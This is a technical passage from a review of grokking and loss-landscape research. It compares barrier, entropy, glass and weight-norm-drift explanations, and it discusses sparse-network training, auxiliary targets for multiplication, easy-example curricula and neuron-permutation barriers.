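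With 13 primes from 53 to 251 and 50 random seeds per setting, the change in m became sharper as p grew. They then computed

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²)

where the angle brackets stand for averages over seeds. At a phase transition, the curves of U against f for different sizes should cross at about the same point. Theirs crossed near f = 0.39, and near 0.42 in a second set of runs with primes up to 397. The largest variance in m between seeds also kept growing with p instead of levelling off, as it would in a smooth change.

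They could not tell whether the transition is first-order. At the two largest primes U fell below zero, which points to a first-order transition, but the seeds did not split into two groups, as they should if two states coexist. U itself is also somewhat doubtful because it depends on where m is zero. Symmetry fixes that point for a magnet, but here m is zero when the five directions hold exactly half of the variance, which has no special meaning.

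A more important limitation is that Bi and colleagues measured the state at the end of training, after at most 40,000 steps, rather than the delay, so a slow run can look like one that never generalises. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, met this problem in experiments on modular addition. In one setting, none of their 16 runs generalised before 20,000 steps, but at least 12 had by 30,000. The boundary near f = 0.4 may therefore partly mark where the delay exceeds 40,000 steps.

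### Counting parameter settings

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* asks how much of parameter space belongs to each combination of training loss and test accuracy. If V is the volume of all settings with a given combination, the entropy is S = ln V. Random draws cannot measure it, because practically every random network has a high loss and guesses at chance. Wang–Landau sampling solves this problem by pushing the search away from combinations it has already visited:

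1. Divide the possible combinations into bins, and start with an entropy estimate of zero for each.
2. Let the parameters wander, with a force that pushes them towards bins with lower estimates.
3. Keep adding a small amount to the estimate of whichever bin the network is in.
4. Reduce these additions over time, until the estimates settle and the network visits all bins equally often.

The chance of finding the network in a bin is proportional to V·exp(−estimate), where V is the bin's volume. When all bins are equally likely, each estimate equals ln V plus a constant, so a bin with 1,000 times the volume of another has an estimate 6.9 higher. Pakman and colleagues used the same principle in a random walk over binary weights, but here the weights are continuous and move like particles with momentum.

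The researchers mapped three tasks modulo 67 for a one-layer transformer, with half the examples in the training set. Mapping ordinary addition took 60 million updates, at roughly 100 GPU-hours per million. On this map, a training run with the AdamW optimiser traces an L. The loss first falls while test accuracy stays low, and then test accuracy rises while the loss stays low. Along this second stretch, they found no dip in entropy between the memorising and generalising settings, which they call the absence of an entropy barrier.

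Most parameter settings with low training loss also generalised well, for addition and for the harder x² + y. A network that has only memorised is therefore in an unusual part of the low-loss region. For x³ + xy² + y, which the network never learned, typical low-loss settings failed on unseen examples.

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) had also used Wang–Landau sampling and found that trained networks generalised much worse than typical weight settings with the same loss. Pakman and colleagues found the opposite for binary weights. The volume of continuous weights depends on the range they may take, and the grokking researchers set that range to cover the values training usually reaches.

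The researchers compare memorisation to the formation of glass. A liquid that cools slowly can crystallise, but one that cools fast gets stuck in a disordered state and then rearranges very slowly. Similarly, AdamW lowers the training loss so quickly that the network ends up in an atypical region, where the gradients are too small to move it out quickly. When they fixed the weight norm (the length of the vector of all weights) at 30, which largely prevents grokking, AdamW stayed close to the typical settings throughout.

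They also built an optimiser, WanD, that applies Wang–Landau sampling to the training loss alone and adds noise. With WanD, training and test accuracy rose almost together, mainly because it fitted the training data later. It generalised after about 2,000 steps, as AdamW did. If memorisation trapped the network, avoiding it should have saved steps. This comparison is only suggestive, since the two optimisers differ in many other ways.

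### What "no barrier" means

The map compresses hundreds of thousands of parameters into two numbers, which can hide a bottleneck. For example, the low-loss settings could form two separate regions, one with test accuracies from 0 to 60% and the other with accuracies from 40 to 100%. The map would then show plenty of low-loss settings at every accuracy, even though no low-loss path joins the two regions. The sampler would not reveal the problem either, because it also visits high-loss settings and could move between the regions through them.

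The map does not refute Rubin and colleagues' theory, although the glass study claims it does. The study argues that a first-order transition needs a jump, whereas typical test accuracy changes continuously with the training loss. But when switched and unswitched neurons coexist, the network's average output changes gradually as more neurons switch, even if each one switches abruptly. A barrier for a single neuron would hardly show on the map, because one neuron among hundreds has little effect on loss or accuracy.

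Kozyrev proposes that the delay is the time it takes to cross an entropy barrier. On his account, a network that has memorised its data wanders at random over the zero-loss set until it finds a wide region containing the general solution. If directed motion covers a distance in n steps, a random walk needs about n² steps to cover it. So if memorising takes 1,000 steps, generalising should take a million, as Power and colleagues observed. But the match depends on the random steps being as long as the directed ones. If they were a tenth as long, the walk would take a hundred times as many steps.

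Kozyrev also explains why more data shortens the delay. If each new training example removes a fixed share of the zero-loss set, the region where the network wanders shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, and the network reaches the exit exponentially sooner. This explanation only works if the exit is narrow, and the two-number map might not show such an exit even if it exists.

An ordinary training run gives more direct evidence about loss barriers than the map does. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* that the training loss in the glass study fell steadily as the network went from memorising to generalising. Such a run is a path between the two solutions on which the loss never rises, so the barrier along the best path is zero.

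Entropy barriers cannot explain every case of grokking either. Truong and colleagues trained on the full training set at every step, with no added noise, and their networks still grokked. Without noise there is no random walk or entropic force. A loss barrier would have stopped these networks permanently, as it would the deep linear networks that Ersoy and Wiesner trapped on purpose. AdamW takes finite steps and can become briefly unstable, which may act a little like noise. Still, the simplest explanation is that these networks were moving slowly down a very gentle slope.

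### Shaking a network out of memorisation

Chan and colleagues measured how a transformer moves through parameter space as it groks x² + y modulo 67. The distance it covered in 20 epochs fell from about 1 at the start of training to 0.01 by epoch 100, and towards 0.0001 by the end. Its path also became nearly straight. When they copied the network and gave each copy slightly different noise, copies made later in training stayed more alike. Chan and colleagues interpret these results as signs of glassy behaviour, in which a system becomes harder to disturb as it ages.

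A slow descent would produce the same signs. A network trapped in a well would jitter around one point, but this one kept moving in a steady direction. Copies that barely move also take longer to drift apart, whatever slows them down.

Chan and colleagues tried to free the network by swapping randomly chosen pairs of parameter values within a layer whenever the path became too straight. Each round moved about 2% of the layer's values. Physicists use similar swaps of particles to speed up simulations of glass. The network generalised after about 650 epochs with swaps and no weight decay, compared with about 3,000 for AdamW with weight decay. Adding strong Gaussian noise to the parameters gave a similar speed-up.

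These results show that disruption can shorten the delay, but they don't establish what caused it. Chan and colleagues undid a swap only if it raised the training loss above that of the untrained network, so a swap could carry the network over almost any loss barrier, but it could also carry it through a narrow exit or off a shallow slope. The effect of Gaussian noise does fit the map. If the low-loss region widens towards the general solution, the entropic force points that way, and more noise should shorten the wait. The reverse happens in the narrowing valley, where noise prolongs a plateau.

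Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *The Grokked Illusion*, examined whether networks reach equilibrium when they generalise, as the glass account originally held. They compared a network trained by AdamW with a typical low-loss network found by Wang–Landau sampling. Both had a weight norm of 30 and classified every unseen sum correctly. The researchers then trained each of them to memorise 500 new examples as well, while continuing to train on the original data:

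| New examples | Accuracy on original test sums, AdamW network | Accuracy on original test sums, sampled network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | About 75% | About 95% |
| x² + y modulo 37 | About 84% | Above 98% |
| x + y modulo 37 | About 97% | About 100% |

The two networks therefore differed even though their test accuracy was the same, so a network can generalise perfectly without reaching equilibrium. The comparison has two weaknesses. The sampled network started with a higher training loss (about 0.37 against 0.14), and fixing the norm at 30 largely removes grokking, so the AdamW network in the main experiment had not gone through the usual delay.

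### Slow shrinking of the weights

The norm-drift account explains the delay without noise or a barrier. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the correct answer is always x₁. Its only training example has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so the training loss is (w₁ − 1)², which does not depend on w₂. The weights start at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 5, with a weight decay of λ = 0.001. Gradient descent brings w₁ to within about 1% of the right value in 2.3 units of time. Only weight decay acts on w₂, which shrinks as 5·exp(−λt).

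If x₂ is 1 or −1 in the test examples, and an answer counts as correct when its error is below 0.5, test accuracy stays at zero until w₂ falls below 0.5, then jumps to 100%. The jump happens after ln(10)/λ ≈ 2,300 units of time, a thousand times longer than the model took to fit its training example. With a tenth of the weight decay, the delay would be ten times longer.

*Omnigrok* (2022) had already attributed the delay to slow motion through a region of nearly vanishing gradients. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a general version for training by smooth descent:

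dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

As the strength of weight decay, λ, becomes very small, training splits into two phases. First, the weight vector w follows the path it would take without weight decay until it reaches a connected set of minima of the training loss F. Then, after a time of order 1/λ, it drifts along that set in the direction that shrinks its norm fastest. F stays at its minimum during the drift, so there is no barrier to cross. In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) proved a similar result and found that simulating the predicted drift reproduced both the delay in generalisation and the features the network learned.

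In one experiment, Boursier and colleagues trained a model to fill in a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from half of its entries, with λ = 0.001. The model fitted the known entries almost at once, using many more than three components. The surplus components began to shrink at about time 100, and by time 10,000 the model had recovered the true matrix.

The theorem does not guarantee better test performance, which requires the general solution to have smaller weights than the memorised one. The theorem also assumes that the weights stay bounded without weight decay. This excludes classifiers that fit their data perfectly under the usual log loss, because larger weights keep lowering the loss. Most experiments on modular addition use such classifiers.

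*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tested the dependence on weight decay with addition modulo 97, using ten seeds per setting:

| Weight decay λ | Runs that generalised | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – |

Increasing weight decay tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, cut the delay sixfold. The delay is closer to inversely proportional to weight decay after accounting for how far the weights had to shrink. If weight decay alone changed the weights, their squared norm would fall as exp(−2ηλt), where η = 0.001 is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and t is the number of steps. The delay times λ, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the squared norm fell, should then be 500 steps. The measured values were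 between 434 and 625. But this calculation uses the final norm measured in the runs, so it does not explain why the networks generalised at that norm.

At λ = 2, the squared norm was 599 after fitting the data and 602 after generalising, so a shrinking norm cannot explain those long waits. Strong weight decay also creates traps in deep linear networks, which makes this setting a better place to look for a barrier than ordinary grokking.

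### Holding the norm fixed

If generalisation depends on the weights shrinking, a network whose weight norm cannot shrink should never generalise. Truong and colleagues tested this with a two-layer network that learned addition modulo 59. In ordinary training, it generalised when its weight norm had fallen to about 55. That value hardly changed with the size of the training set. In new runs, after the network had memorised its data, they rescaled the weights at every step to hold the norm fixed:

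| Norm as a multiple of 55 | Median steps to generalise |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The network generalised at every norm, but took much longer at high norms. Up to a norm multiple of about 1.25, the time to generalise grew exponentially with the norm. Rescaling the norm once had little effect because it soon returned to its usual course.

Holding the norm fixed also cancels weight decay. Decay multiplies all the weight matrices by 0.999 at each step, and the rescaling restores their overall size, which leaves only the equivalent of a 0.1% higher learning rate. These networks therefore generalised without their weights shrinking further, by following the slight slope that remained in the training loss.

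The exponential dependence on the norm is not evidence of a barrier, even though it resembles Arrhenius's law, because the training had no noise. Larger weights may cause it by making the network more confident in its memorised answers, which weakens the gradient. But AdamW largely compensates for weak gradients, so this may not fully explain the dependence, and Truong and colleagues do not explain the exponent.

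They found the same pattern in a small attention model, where raising the norm multiple from 0.85 to 1.15 lengthened the wait from 718 steps to about 74,000. With layer normalisation, which makes the output largely independent of the size of most weights, holding any one group of weights at a high norm lengthened the wait by a factor of about two at most. Weight decay may therefore speed up grokking mainly by bringing the network to a norm at which it learns the general solution faster.

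Networks can grok without their weights shrinking. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Junior, 2025) found many cases in which networks without weight decay generalised while their norm grew. WanD's solutions had norms around 175. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) gives a model in which the delay can persist without weight decay, and *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) lists such cases among those that norm drift cannot explain.

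### Which observations separate the accounts

The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict when an experiment removes one possible cause of the delay:

| Account | Ten times less weight decay | Weight norm held fixed | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise carries the network over a barrier | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Never generalises |
| The network wanders to a wider region | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Never generalises |
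| Glass-like slowing due to weak gradients | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Generalises slowly |
| The weights slowly shrink | Wait about ten times longer | Never generalises | Wait hardly changes |
| Observed in modular addition | Wait six times longer | Generalises, later at higher norms | Generalises |

No account predicts every result in the bottom row. The norm drift account predicts the effect of weight decay best, but it fails when the norm is fixed. The glass account fits the run without noise, but it makes too few definite predictions for the other results to contradict it. The two accounts could both be partly right, since both describe slow movement that doesn't involve a barrier.

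If the delay came from a single barrier crossing, its standard deviation between runs would be about as large as its mean. In the weight-decay experiment, the standard deviation was only 10% to 18% of the mean for λ between 0.1 and 1, which is also evidence against a single crossing.

Several features of grokking do not help us choose between the accounts. A smooth change inside the network can make test accuracy jump, as the two-weight example shows, so the jump is not evidence of a phase transition. Kozyrev's theory explains why less data lengthens the wait, but a slow descent could also take longer if fewer examples favoured the general circuit. The gradual growth of that circuit fits both a slow descent and a version of Rubin and colleagues' theory in which neurons cross their barriers one at a time. The random waits of many neurons would largely average out, so the total delay would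 vary little between runs.

Tracking individual neurons in a run with noise would distinguish these last two possibilities. If neurons switch abruptly at scattered times, each probably has its own barrier, whereas in a slow descent they should all change gradually. Removing the noise partway through would also test this, since only a slow descent would continue without it.

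## Whether extra parameters or intermediate targets open a route

In grokking, a network replaces one way of computing its answers with another. In the Alignment Forum exchange, the person who defended the downhill route sketched how a large network could make this switch without its loss rising, because it has room for both algorithms at once.

### Two algorithms side by side

Suppose that algorithms A and B use separate parameters and that the network outputs

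a·A + (1 − a)·B

where training can adjust a. The usual losses are convex in the output, which means that the loss of a mixture is never higher than the same mixture of the two losses:

L(a·A + (1 − a)·B) ≤ a·L(A) + (1 − a)·L(B)

If B has the lower loss, the right-hand side never exceeds L(A), so lowering a from 1 to 0 takes the network from A to B without raising its loss above L(A).

This answers the commenter's worry about multiplier circuits, because the network never has to rely on a half-converted multiplier. But training may not go all the way to B. If the correct output is 10, A gives 12 and B gives 9, the squared loss is 4 for A and 1 for B, but zero for the mixture that puts weight a = ⅓ on A. Gradient descent would stop there and keep both algorithms.

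The commenter replied that going from A and B together to B alone is only pruning. The network must first build B, and once A fits the data, little error remains to make B grow. Suppose the target is 1, A supplies 0.95 of it, and B contributes the product uv of two weights that both start at 0.001. If A stays fixed, the loss is ½(0.05 − uv)², and u and v grow as exp(0.05t). They take 46 units of time to grow tenfold, compared with 2.3 if A were absent. B stops growing when uv reaches 0.05, because the error is then zero. After that, shifting output from A to B leaves the training loss unchanged, so only another influence, such as weight decay, can favour B.

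Rohin Shah made a similar point about grokking in a comment on Pope's post, saying that a network that has memorised its data has tiny gradients, so it can't switch quickly. If that is the only obstacle, a much higher learning rate should speed up generalisation once it has begun. Tom Lieberum found that this worked on modular addition but never on a task with permutations. On modular division, raising the rate fivefold midway destroyed the network's progress, although the same rate worked well from the start of training. These failures are only weak evidence against Shah's explanation, because the learning rate has to be low enough for the steepest direction in the landscape, and the direction that builds B may be far shallower.

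In modular addition, B can start forming before A is finished. The forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* points out that the general circuit grows gradually from about the beginning of training, when the errors are still large. This early growth is possible only if a partly formed circuit already lowers the loss a little. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* stresses that SGD follows the immediate gradient. An algorithm that lowers the loss only when it is complete is therefore at a disadvantage, however simple it is.

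### Extra weights in a sparse network

The mixing argument depends on spare parameters. Experiments on sparse networks, in which most weights are fixed at zero, test whether spare parameters help. In *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*, Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) studied ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They first trained the full network while gradually removing its smallest weights, which is called pruning. Removing 80% of the weights barely reduced its accuracy.

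They then took the list of surviving weights, called a mask, and trained new networks that had only those weights from the start. These networks were clearly less accurate than the pruned one. The pruned solution lies in the same parameter space, so training missed a good solution that was known to exist.

Evci and colleagues found no barrier between the starting points and that solution. They measured the training loss along the straight line from the initial weights to the pruned solution, a test that *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* had introduced on smaller networks. The loss fell all the way, both from the original initial weights and from fresh random ones. This loss includes a weight penalty. The classification loss alone also fell throughout from the sparse starting points, but it rose slightly before dropping on the line from the full initial network.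 Gradient descent still went elsewhere because it follows the steepest downward slope at each point, without using any information about where the line leads.

The straight line from the failed solution to the pruned solution had a barrier as high as the loss of an untrained network. Evci and colleagues then searched for curved paths using Garipov and colleagues' method. When the curve could use only the weights in the mask, the barrier was much lower than on the straight line but did not disappear, and adding a second adjustable bend did not lower it further. When the curve could use all the weights, they consistently found paths on which the loss fell along almost the entire length.

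This experiment is better evidence about missed solutions than the path searches between two successful networks, because its path starts from a failed one. The extra weights were guaranteed not to raise the barrier on the best path, since every path through the sparse network's parameter space is also available in the full network's. The experiment shows that they also make a good path simple enough to find with a single bend.

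Evci and colleagues acknowledge that the failed search among the sparse weights doesn't establish a barrier. They call the failed solution a bad local minimum because the average gradient was very small, but they did not measure the curvature, so the solution could be a saddle point.

They also did not free the missing weights at the failed solution and continue gradient descent, which would show whether training follows the new route. Some indirect evidence suggests that it can. Methods that change the mask during training generally do better than a fixed mask, though usually not as well as pruning. The extra weights also do not need to be active at the start. When Evci and colleagues set the weights outside the mask to zero but then trained all the weights, the network reached its usual accuracy of about 76%.

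### A neuron that cannot change sign

A single neuron is enough to show how an extra weight can help. Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, studied a neuron with one input x that outputs a·max(wx, 0) and has to learn max(x, 0). Any positive a and w with aw = 1 solve the task. If x comes from a standard normal distribution, half the mean-square error is

¼(1 + a²w²) when w is negative, and ¼(1 − aw)² when w is positive

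Suppose training starts at a = 1 and w = −1. Along the straight line to the solution at a = 1, w = 1, the loss falls from ½ to ¼ and then to zero. Gradient descent leaves this line because shrinking a as well as w lowers the loss faster. Both approach zero together, and training stalls at a loss of ¼. As with the sparse ResNet-50, training misses a solution even though the loss falls all the way along a straight line to it.

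The point where the neuron stalls is a saddle, since making both weights slightly positive would lower the loss. Minibatch noise doesn't help the neuron leave, because while w is negative, a positive x produces no gradient and a negative x only pulls w towards zero.

If the neuron has a second input that is irrelevant to the task, its two input weights form a vector in a plane, which can turn from the wrong direction to the right one without shrinking to zero. Gradient descent does turn it, and the second weight fades to zero by the end of training. Pruning can then remove that weight, although gradient descent could not have reached the solution without it. This works only if a starts positive, because extra inputs do not help a to change sign.

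Gadhikar and colleagues proved that the new direction matters, not just the number of parameters. If w starts negative, gradient descent with infinitely small steps cannot reach the solution under any smooth rewriting of a and w in terms of other parameters, because w would have to pass through zero, where the slope vanishes. The theorem covers only this one neuron, and large steps or noise added directly to the weights could carry w past zero.

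The Sign-In method replaces each weight with the product of two numbers. This doubles the number of trainable values without expanding what the network can compute, but it helps weights change sign. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that keeps a random 10% of its weights from 71.6% to 72.2%. This closed about a fifth of the gap to AC/DC, a method that alternates between training the full network and a sparse one, which reached 74.7%.

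### What the full network contributes

If weights struggle to pass through zero, a sparse network should train well when every weight starts with the right sign. Gadhikar and colleagues tested this with masks from AC/DC and two other methods, RiGL and STR, which also draw on the full network during training. They kept 10% of the weights in ResNet-50 and trained the sparse network again from different starting points:

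| Starting weights | AC/DC mask | RiGL mask | STR mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.6% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| Learned sizes, random signs | 70.9% | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| Learned signs, random sizes | 74.9% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| Accuracy of the original method | 74.7% | 73.8% | 73.7% |

The signs alone recovered the full accuracy, and the sizes contributed almost nothing. The signs also settle early, since those from the tenth epoch already gave 74.0% accuracy with the AC/DC mask.

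A good route therefore exists within the sparse weights, and training follows it from the right starting point. Evci and colleagues suggested that a network may need the missing weights to escape from a bad solution. That could still be true, since these networks started with the correct signs and never had to escape. Those signs came from training the full network, and at one bit for each of the roughly 2.5 million remaining weights, they carry a lot of information about where the solution lies.

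Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, found another reason for the failures: a mask from one network may not suit a network with different initial weights, because the corresponding neurons are in different positions. They trained two full networks, matched their neurons by activity, and reordered the first network's mask to fit the second. For a ResNet-20 with 90% of its weights removed, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.7% to 89.4%. Using the original mask with the first network's own early weights gave 91.2%.

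Reordering closed a little over a quarter of that gap, and on ImageNet it added nearly two percentage points at high sparsity. The remaining gap shrank in wider networks, where the matching is more accurate. But the method still depends on the full network. Even with a reordered mask, training did poorly from random weights and improved when it started from weights that had already had some ordinary training.

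### A running total for multiplication

Another approach changes what the network has to predict during training, rather than giving it more directions to move in, as with the sparse networks. Bai and colleagues trained a small transformer that failed to learn four-digit multiplication from problems and answers alone, but mastered it when the training text at first included the working. They removed eight more symbols of the working at each epoch, so each stage started from a network that could already do a slightly easier version of the task.

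The network trained only on answers got about 1% of its training problems right and had not improved after 60 epochs, so it failed to fit the training data rather than memorising it without generalising. It first learned the highest digit and the two lowest, then the third-lowest, but never the four in between.

Bai and colleagues also found a way to train the same two-layer network without showing it any working. In long multiplication, each digit of the answer comes from a running total, which is the sum of the relevant products of digits plus the carry from the previous column. For 12 × 34:

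1. The units column gives 2 × 4 = 8, so the last digit is 8 and nothing carries over.
2. The tens column gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and 1 carries over.
3. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

They attached a linear readout to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained the readouts to predict the running total for each digit. They added the squared error of these predictions to the ordinary loss. With this auxiliary loss, the network reached 99% accuracy.

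A short calculation suggests why the running total helps. The fourth-lowest digit of the answer depends on four products in its own column. Suppose that all the digits of the two numbers are random, and ignore the carry. A network that knows only some of the four products can then do this well:

| Products known | Best chance of guessing the digit | Variance of the running total explained |
|---|---|---|
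| 0 | 10.7% | 0% |
| 1 | 11.6% | 25% |
| 2 | 14.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 75% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

The digit is the remainder after dividing the total by 10, so, as with parity, learning only some of the products barely helps the network predict it. When the network has to predict the total, each product it learns reduces the error by the same amount. The auxiliary loss therefore provides a gradient where the ordinary loss has almost none.

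The success of the auxiliary loss doesn't show whether the network trained only on answers was in a local minimum or at a saddle. At a local minimum, the gradients for the individual digits would have to cancel out, but Bai and colleagues report only each gradient's size. Measuring the smallest curvature, as Sahasrabudhe did on the selector task, would help distinguish the two.

A test that takes less compute would be to add the auxiliary loss to the network that has already failed and watch the ordinary loss as training continues. If the ordinary loss fell to near zero without first rising, the training run would be a path without a barrier. If it rose first, the test would not show whether such a path exists.

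These results come from small networks trained on little besides problems and answers. Current AI systems can write out the intermediate steps or use a calculator, so the results do not set a limit on them. Training can also succeed without such help. Bai and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% on multiplication after fine-tuning.

### Whether the layout is to blame

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, where a digit of the answer depends on digits far away in the text. Wei (2026) replies in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that these dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line. Wei arranges two binary numbers as a grid, in which the cell in row i and column j holds the product of bit i of one number and bit j of the other. Multiplication then needs only local steps.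 Values move diagonally towards the first column, where each cell keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next row.

Wei trained a cellular automaton with 321 parameters to multiply numbers of two to six bits. The automaton is a small network that repeatedly applies the same rule to every cell and its immediate neighbours. After training, it multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without an error, with 50 random pairs tested at each of the longer lengths.

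This shows that a suitable layout can make multiplication very easy to learn, but Wei changed much more than the layout. The grid already contains every product of two bits, which the first layer of Bai and colleagues' successful network had to learn to compute. Each cell also has a second input that indicates whether its value is odd or even, so the network doesn't have to learn to take remainders.

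Most importantly, Wei trained the automaton on random intermediate states of the grid, each paired with the correct next state, so it had a target for every step of the calculation and never had to learn from final answers alone. The experiment therefore supports intermediate targets as an explanation at least as much as it supports layout. Training the same automaton on the same grid with only the final products as targets would separate the two explanations.

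Wei tested five other networks, including three transformers, with the same grid and targets. All learned to predict single steps perfectly, but when they had to apply the steps repeatedly, they failed on numbers longer than those in training. The layout and targets were therefore not enough without a suitable architecture. But this test was harder than Bai and colleagues', whose networks only had to multiply numbers of the same length as in training.

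Wei's experiments also contain a simple test of extra parameters, with ten random seeds for each size of automaton:

| Parameters | Runs that learned to multiply |
|---|---|
| 81 | 3 of 10 |
| 161 | 9 of 10 |
| 321 | 10 of 10 |
| 641 | 10 of 10 |

The three successes with 81 parameters prove that an automaton of that size can represent the rule, but training usually failed to find it. With twice as many parameters, training nearly always succeeded. The larger automaton may have offered a way around an obstacle, as the second input did for the single neuron, or it may have had more chances to start with useful weights. The success rates are consistent with both explanations.

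### Easy examples

Easier problems can serve the same purpose as intermediate targets. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning in which a network gets a reward only for a correct final answer. The task has two chains of n points each. The network starts at a point on one chain and has to name the point at the end of that chain. It names one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and gets a reward of 1 if that end is the correct one.

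A simplified version shows why long chains are a problem. Suppose that at each step the network either moves to the next point or, with probability q, jumps to a random place, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. If the correct end is k steps away, the average reward is

½ + ½(1 − q)^k

Training can raise the reward by lowering q. The slope, which is how fast the reward rises as q falls, is ½k(1 − q)^(k − 1):

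| Steps to the end | Slope at q = 0.2 | Slope at q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 0.00045 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 0.00000001 | 6.8 |

At q = 0.2, a network that starts far from the end almost always jumps at some point, so its reward is practically a coin toss and hardly depends on q. On examples with three steps, the reward still changes steeply with q. Once training on these has lowered q to 0.02, the reward on long examples changes steeply with q too.

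Ran-Milo and colleagues proved both halves of this for a one-layer transformer with simplified attention. If every training example starts at a distance from the end of at least some fixed fraction of the chain's length, the gradient is exponentially small in n, and the network's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n. If a fixed share of the examples starts within a constant distance of the end, training takes time proportional only to n². In that case, the network also solves longer examples than any it trained on.

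In this task, lowering q improves the reward from the start, so the obstacle is an extremely weak slope, not a barrier. The proof assumes that gradients are exact, that only the attention weights are trained, and that the network starts with a slight preference for moving forwards. The part showing that training succeeds also excludes examples of medium difficulty, although experiments succeeded with them included.

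Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters, to solve systems of simple equations, and tested it on problems at difficulty level 15:

| Training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model did far better on the hardest problems, level 15, after training on levels 1 to 10 than after training on level 15 alone. Including easy problems still helped substantially in a separate comparison that kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems the same, so variety alone does not explain their advantage. However, the model trained only on level 15 still solved half of the test problems, so this experiment supports the benefit of easy examples but not the exponential slowdown.

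Making the training problems easier does not always help. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that training only on very easy problems also failed to prepare the model for hard ones. Zarechnev's small adders learned more reliably when their training included more of the harder sums, which have long chains of carries.

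## Whether separate basins hold different circuits

Researchers often imagine the loss landscape as having a separate basin for each way of solving a task. This picture combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that a barrier between two trained networks means they use different circuits, that networks with different circuits always have a barrier between them, and that chance events early in training decide which basin a network ends up in.

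### When training commits to a region

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) devised a way to measure how early in training chance stops mattering. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random order of the data. They then measured the error rate along the straight line between the two finished networks. They counted the network as stable from step k onwards if the highest error on the line was less than two percentage points above the average error of the two finished networks.

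When the copies separated at step zero, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing in every network except a small one for handwritten digits. The larger networks became stable fairly early:

| Network | Images | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
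| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

Copies that separate later have less time to drift apart, which could have produced this pattern by itself. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained each copy of the two CIFAR-10 networks for the full training length after the split, and the results hardly changed.

The table uses error on new images. Measured by error on the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any of the splits Frankle and colleagues tried. The test also does not cover curved paths, which they expected to connect all of these networks. A network may therefore settle into one part of a basin long before anything confines it to that basin.

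The copies may also work in the same way and differ only in the order of their neurons, which is enough to create a loss barrier on the straight line between them in parameter space.

### Barriers that come from the order of the neurons

Suppose that a network with two hidden neurons computes

max(w₁x, 0) + max(w₂x, 0)

and has to learn |x|. Network A has the weights (1, −1) and network B has (−1, 1). Both are perfect. Halfway between them, both weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every x. If x comes from a standard normal distribution, the mean-square loss there is 1.

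A curved path lowers this barrier but cannot remove it. On any path from A to B, w₁ must pass through zero, and the other neuron can then fit only one side of |x|, which leaves a loss of at least ½. A and B contain the same circuit, because swapping B's neurons turns it into A. So even a barrier on the best path does not prove that two networks use different circuits. A third neuron would allow a path with zero loss throughout, as in Draxler and colleagues' exclusive-or example.

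*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* proves a similar result for linear networks with square, invertible weight matrices. The perfect solutions form separate pieces because a matrix's determinant cannot change sign without passing through zero, where the matrix stops being invertible. Exchanging two neurons flips the sign, so reordering neurons connects all the pieces when each layer has at least two.

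Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that neuron order accounts for nearly all barriers between wide networks trained by SGD. *REPAIR* (2022) formalizes this as the claim that each network has a single reordering that removes the barrier to every other network. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that any two networks would then each have a low-loss line to the same reordered copy of a third, so two straight segments would connect them without reordering either one. A weaker version of the conjecture allows a different reordering for each pair. Experiments that align two networks at a time can support only the weaker version.

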